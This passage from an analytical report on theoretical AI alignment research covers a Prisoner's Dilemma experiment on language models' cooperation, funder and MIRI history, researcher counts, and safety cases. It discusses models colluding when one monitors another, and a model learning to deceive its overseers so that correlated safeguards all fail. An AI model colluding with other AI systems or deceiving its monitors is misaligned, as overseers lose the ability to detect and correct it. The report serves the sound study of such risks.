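Kundu and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one suggested at the end of the previous section. They had nine language models play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, taking ten answers at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and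 80%.

Of the other three models, GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, and GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, often reasoning that it could not affect the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but less often at higher levels and never at 100%, a pattern that no decision theory in this report recommends.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperation was selfish. They regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then needed an assumption about what it would do otherwise, and most assumed it would defect. If it matches the agent with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better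 when

3b > 1, or b > 1/3

The threshold of 5/7 in the previous section was based on the assumption that a player who does not match does the opposite. Two agents can therefore agree about evidential decision theory and the similarity score but still choose differently.

The researchers built a theory from this reasoning. In their version of an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy, given that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b. They prove that a player's payoff in such an equilibrium falls short of what everyone would get from the best shared strategy by at most

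R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and n is the number of players. With R = 5 and b = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 0.5 for two players but 1.7 for five, because all the others have to switch too. The models also found it much harder to cooperate in a game with more than two players.

These results are some evidence against Shah's claim, because terms from decision theory describe how several current models choose. But those terms come from evidential and causal decision theory, which philosophers already had decades ago, and not from the newer work on logical counterfactuals or updatelessness.

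The experiment is weaker evidence that any of the models has a stable decision theory. Some cooperated less when the same information described differences instead of similarities, and three cooperated even when told the score was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. An evidential agent should cooperate only if its choice is correlated with the other player's. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own, so they may cooperate more than the true correlation justifies.

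According to Kundu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln found that cooperation depended on whether a model predicted that the other player would reason the same way, not on whether the two players were the same model. Using a different company's model as a monitor may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion.

### What funders and insiders concluded

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, assessed MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, which MIRI then called highly reliable agent design. He thought there was roughly a 25% chance that this work would apply to real AI, and roughly a 75% chance that teaching AI to reason from human examples was more promising. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work, though he thought well of MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy still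 gave MIRI $3.75 million a few months later, partly because an outside expert in machine learning had been very impressed by *Logical Induction*.

Andrew Critch published a ranking of research areas in 2020. Although he had worked on FairBot himself, he gave agent foundations 3 out of 10 for how much it would help prevent human extinction, lower than interpretability and accountability, and 8 out of 10 for educational value. He was more worried about the control of many AIs by many people and institutions than about aligning one AI with one person. The ranking predates the language models that now dominate the field, so it is mainly useful as a record of one insider's views at the time.

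At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that a research effort it had begun in 2017, separate from its agent foundations work, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI's leaders thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt the development of more powerful AI. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team later that year, though some of the team's members have continued the work elsewhere.

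MIRI's decision was mainly a judgement about time. The theorems still hold, and a long halt to AI development would give theorists the years they lack. But MIRI knew the programme better than any outside funder and had good reason to want it to succeed, so its decision is strong evidence that the theory was not close to producing a safe design.

### Who is working on what

Arb Research estimated the number of full-time researchers behind each line of work in the year to November 2025:

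| Line of work | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative work on current models | more than 500 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | 10–100 |
| Theory of several interacting AIs, including program equilibrium | 10 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Tiling | 1–10 |
| Formal theory of agents' behaviour, including Thornley's work on shutdown | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

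The rows below Guaranteed Safe AI add up to between 17 and 48 people. The true number could be outside that range, because Arb Research gave no figure for assistance games or for agent foundations in general, and listed some people under more than one heading. It used only public information, and described even the figure of 500 as true "in some sense". A reader found that the original entry for one organisation listed papers under invented titles, and the compilers corrected the entry.

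Nobody appears to have published a newer count. Arb Research estimates that the whole field grows about 20% a year, but the smaller programmes will not all have matched that average. The figure for Scientist AI is probably too low now, given the money LawZero has raised. Arb Research also listed LeCun's JEPA work at Meta as inactive, but he is now pursuing the same idea at AMI Labs. Investors there are paying for capable systems, and it is unclear how much of their money will go to testing guardrails.

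Funding is spread unevenly too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is listed as a funder of Guaranteed Safe AI, Scientist AI and the learning-theoretic agenda. The only funder listed for brain-like AGI is the Astera Institute, so that programme could end if Astera withdrew its support.

The UK's AISI now offers some public money for the theory of interacting agents through a funding programme called the Alignment Project, which invites work on open-source game theory, commitment and collusion. AISI asks, for instance, how independent two AI systems must be before one can safely monitor the other, and how readable programs should be to each other to encourage cooperation without encouraging collusion. It also wants research on how agents with limited computing power behave, and on what to reward when publishing a forecast changes the event, a problem that Scientist AI shares.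 AISI chose these topics because they bear on particular plans for supervising AI, so a theorist no longer has to persuade a funder that decision theory matters in general.

### Too late or too expensive?

The argument from time applies to almost every programme in this report. Arb Research collected company leaders' predictions of when AI would fully automate AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. Suppose a theory needs ten more years and has a 20% chance of success after that, and there is a 25% chance that dangerous AI takes longer than ten years to arrive. The theory then has a 5% chance (0.25 × 0.2) of being useful. A guardrail with a 90% chance of being ready in time would need only a 5.6% chance of working to match it.

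But this calculation compares whole programmes, while a funder usually has to decide where to add one more researcher. A fourth researcher could easily speed up the learning-theoretic agenda more than a 501st would speed up iterative alignment. AI may also shorten the ten years, since agents can already do most of the work of writing long formal proofs, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues, but checking whether a definition of "agent" or "harm" is right still takes human judgement. AI that speeds up theorists will also speed up developers.

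The argument from cost is strongest against designs that replace the current method entirely, such as Scientist AI, and weaker against additions to it, such as DReST or a guardrail. But even a small cost can matter. If a company that adopts a safer design would lose 10% of its customers to a rival that does not, each company may prefer the riskier design even though all of them would be better off if everyone used the safer one. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and ARIA's change of direction suggests that demonstrating a safer product would not be enough to resolve it. A regulator could resolve it by banning the riskier version, or a large customer, such as an electricity grid operator, could do so by refusing to buy it.

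### Do incidents and safety cases change the picture?

Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face make it harder to argue that the usual approach works well enough, but they do not automatically favour a new architecture. Developers can respond most quickly by improving the sandbox and monitoring more closely, which may prevent an exact repetition. The case for a different approach depends on whether the remaining safeguards could all fail for the same reason.

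*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail. Its premise is that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. Suppose a developer has five safeguards that all fail if a model has learned to deceive its overseers, and the chance of that is 2%. Adding a sixth with the same weakness leaves the risk at 2%, however good it is otherwise, but adding one that does not depend on the model's honesty would reduce the risk to 1%, even if it failed half the time. This is a good reason to fund unusual programmes that nobody would trust on their own, provided that researchers can show they fail in different circumstances from the other safeguards.

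Pauses in development would also help some programmes more than others. A few weeks might be enough to repair a sandbox or try DReST on existing tasks, but would make little difference to a theory that needs ten years or to a company that had to train a new kind of model from the beginning.

Demand for safety cases could have a more lasting effect. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When Arb Research compiled its survey, most of the large Western developers were subject to the European Union's code of practice, California's SB 53 or both, but neither requires a mathematical proof of safety. Arb Research describes a programme in which 5 to 10 researchers, with funding from AISI, try to strengthen safety cases by proving that a training or oversight process would work if it had enough data and computing power.

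Proofs from the programmes in this report could serve the same purpose, but a safety case has to justify the premises as well as the proof. A regulator who received Scientist AI's safety bound would ask for evidence that R_shell is small, and one who received a verified controller would ask how often its world model had been wrong. If regulators start asking these questions, the most valuable next step for several programmes would be an experiment that tests an assumption they already rely on.
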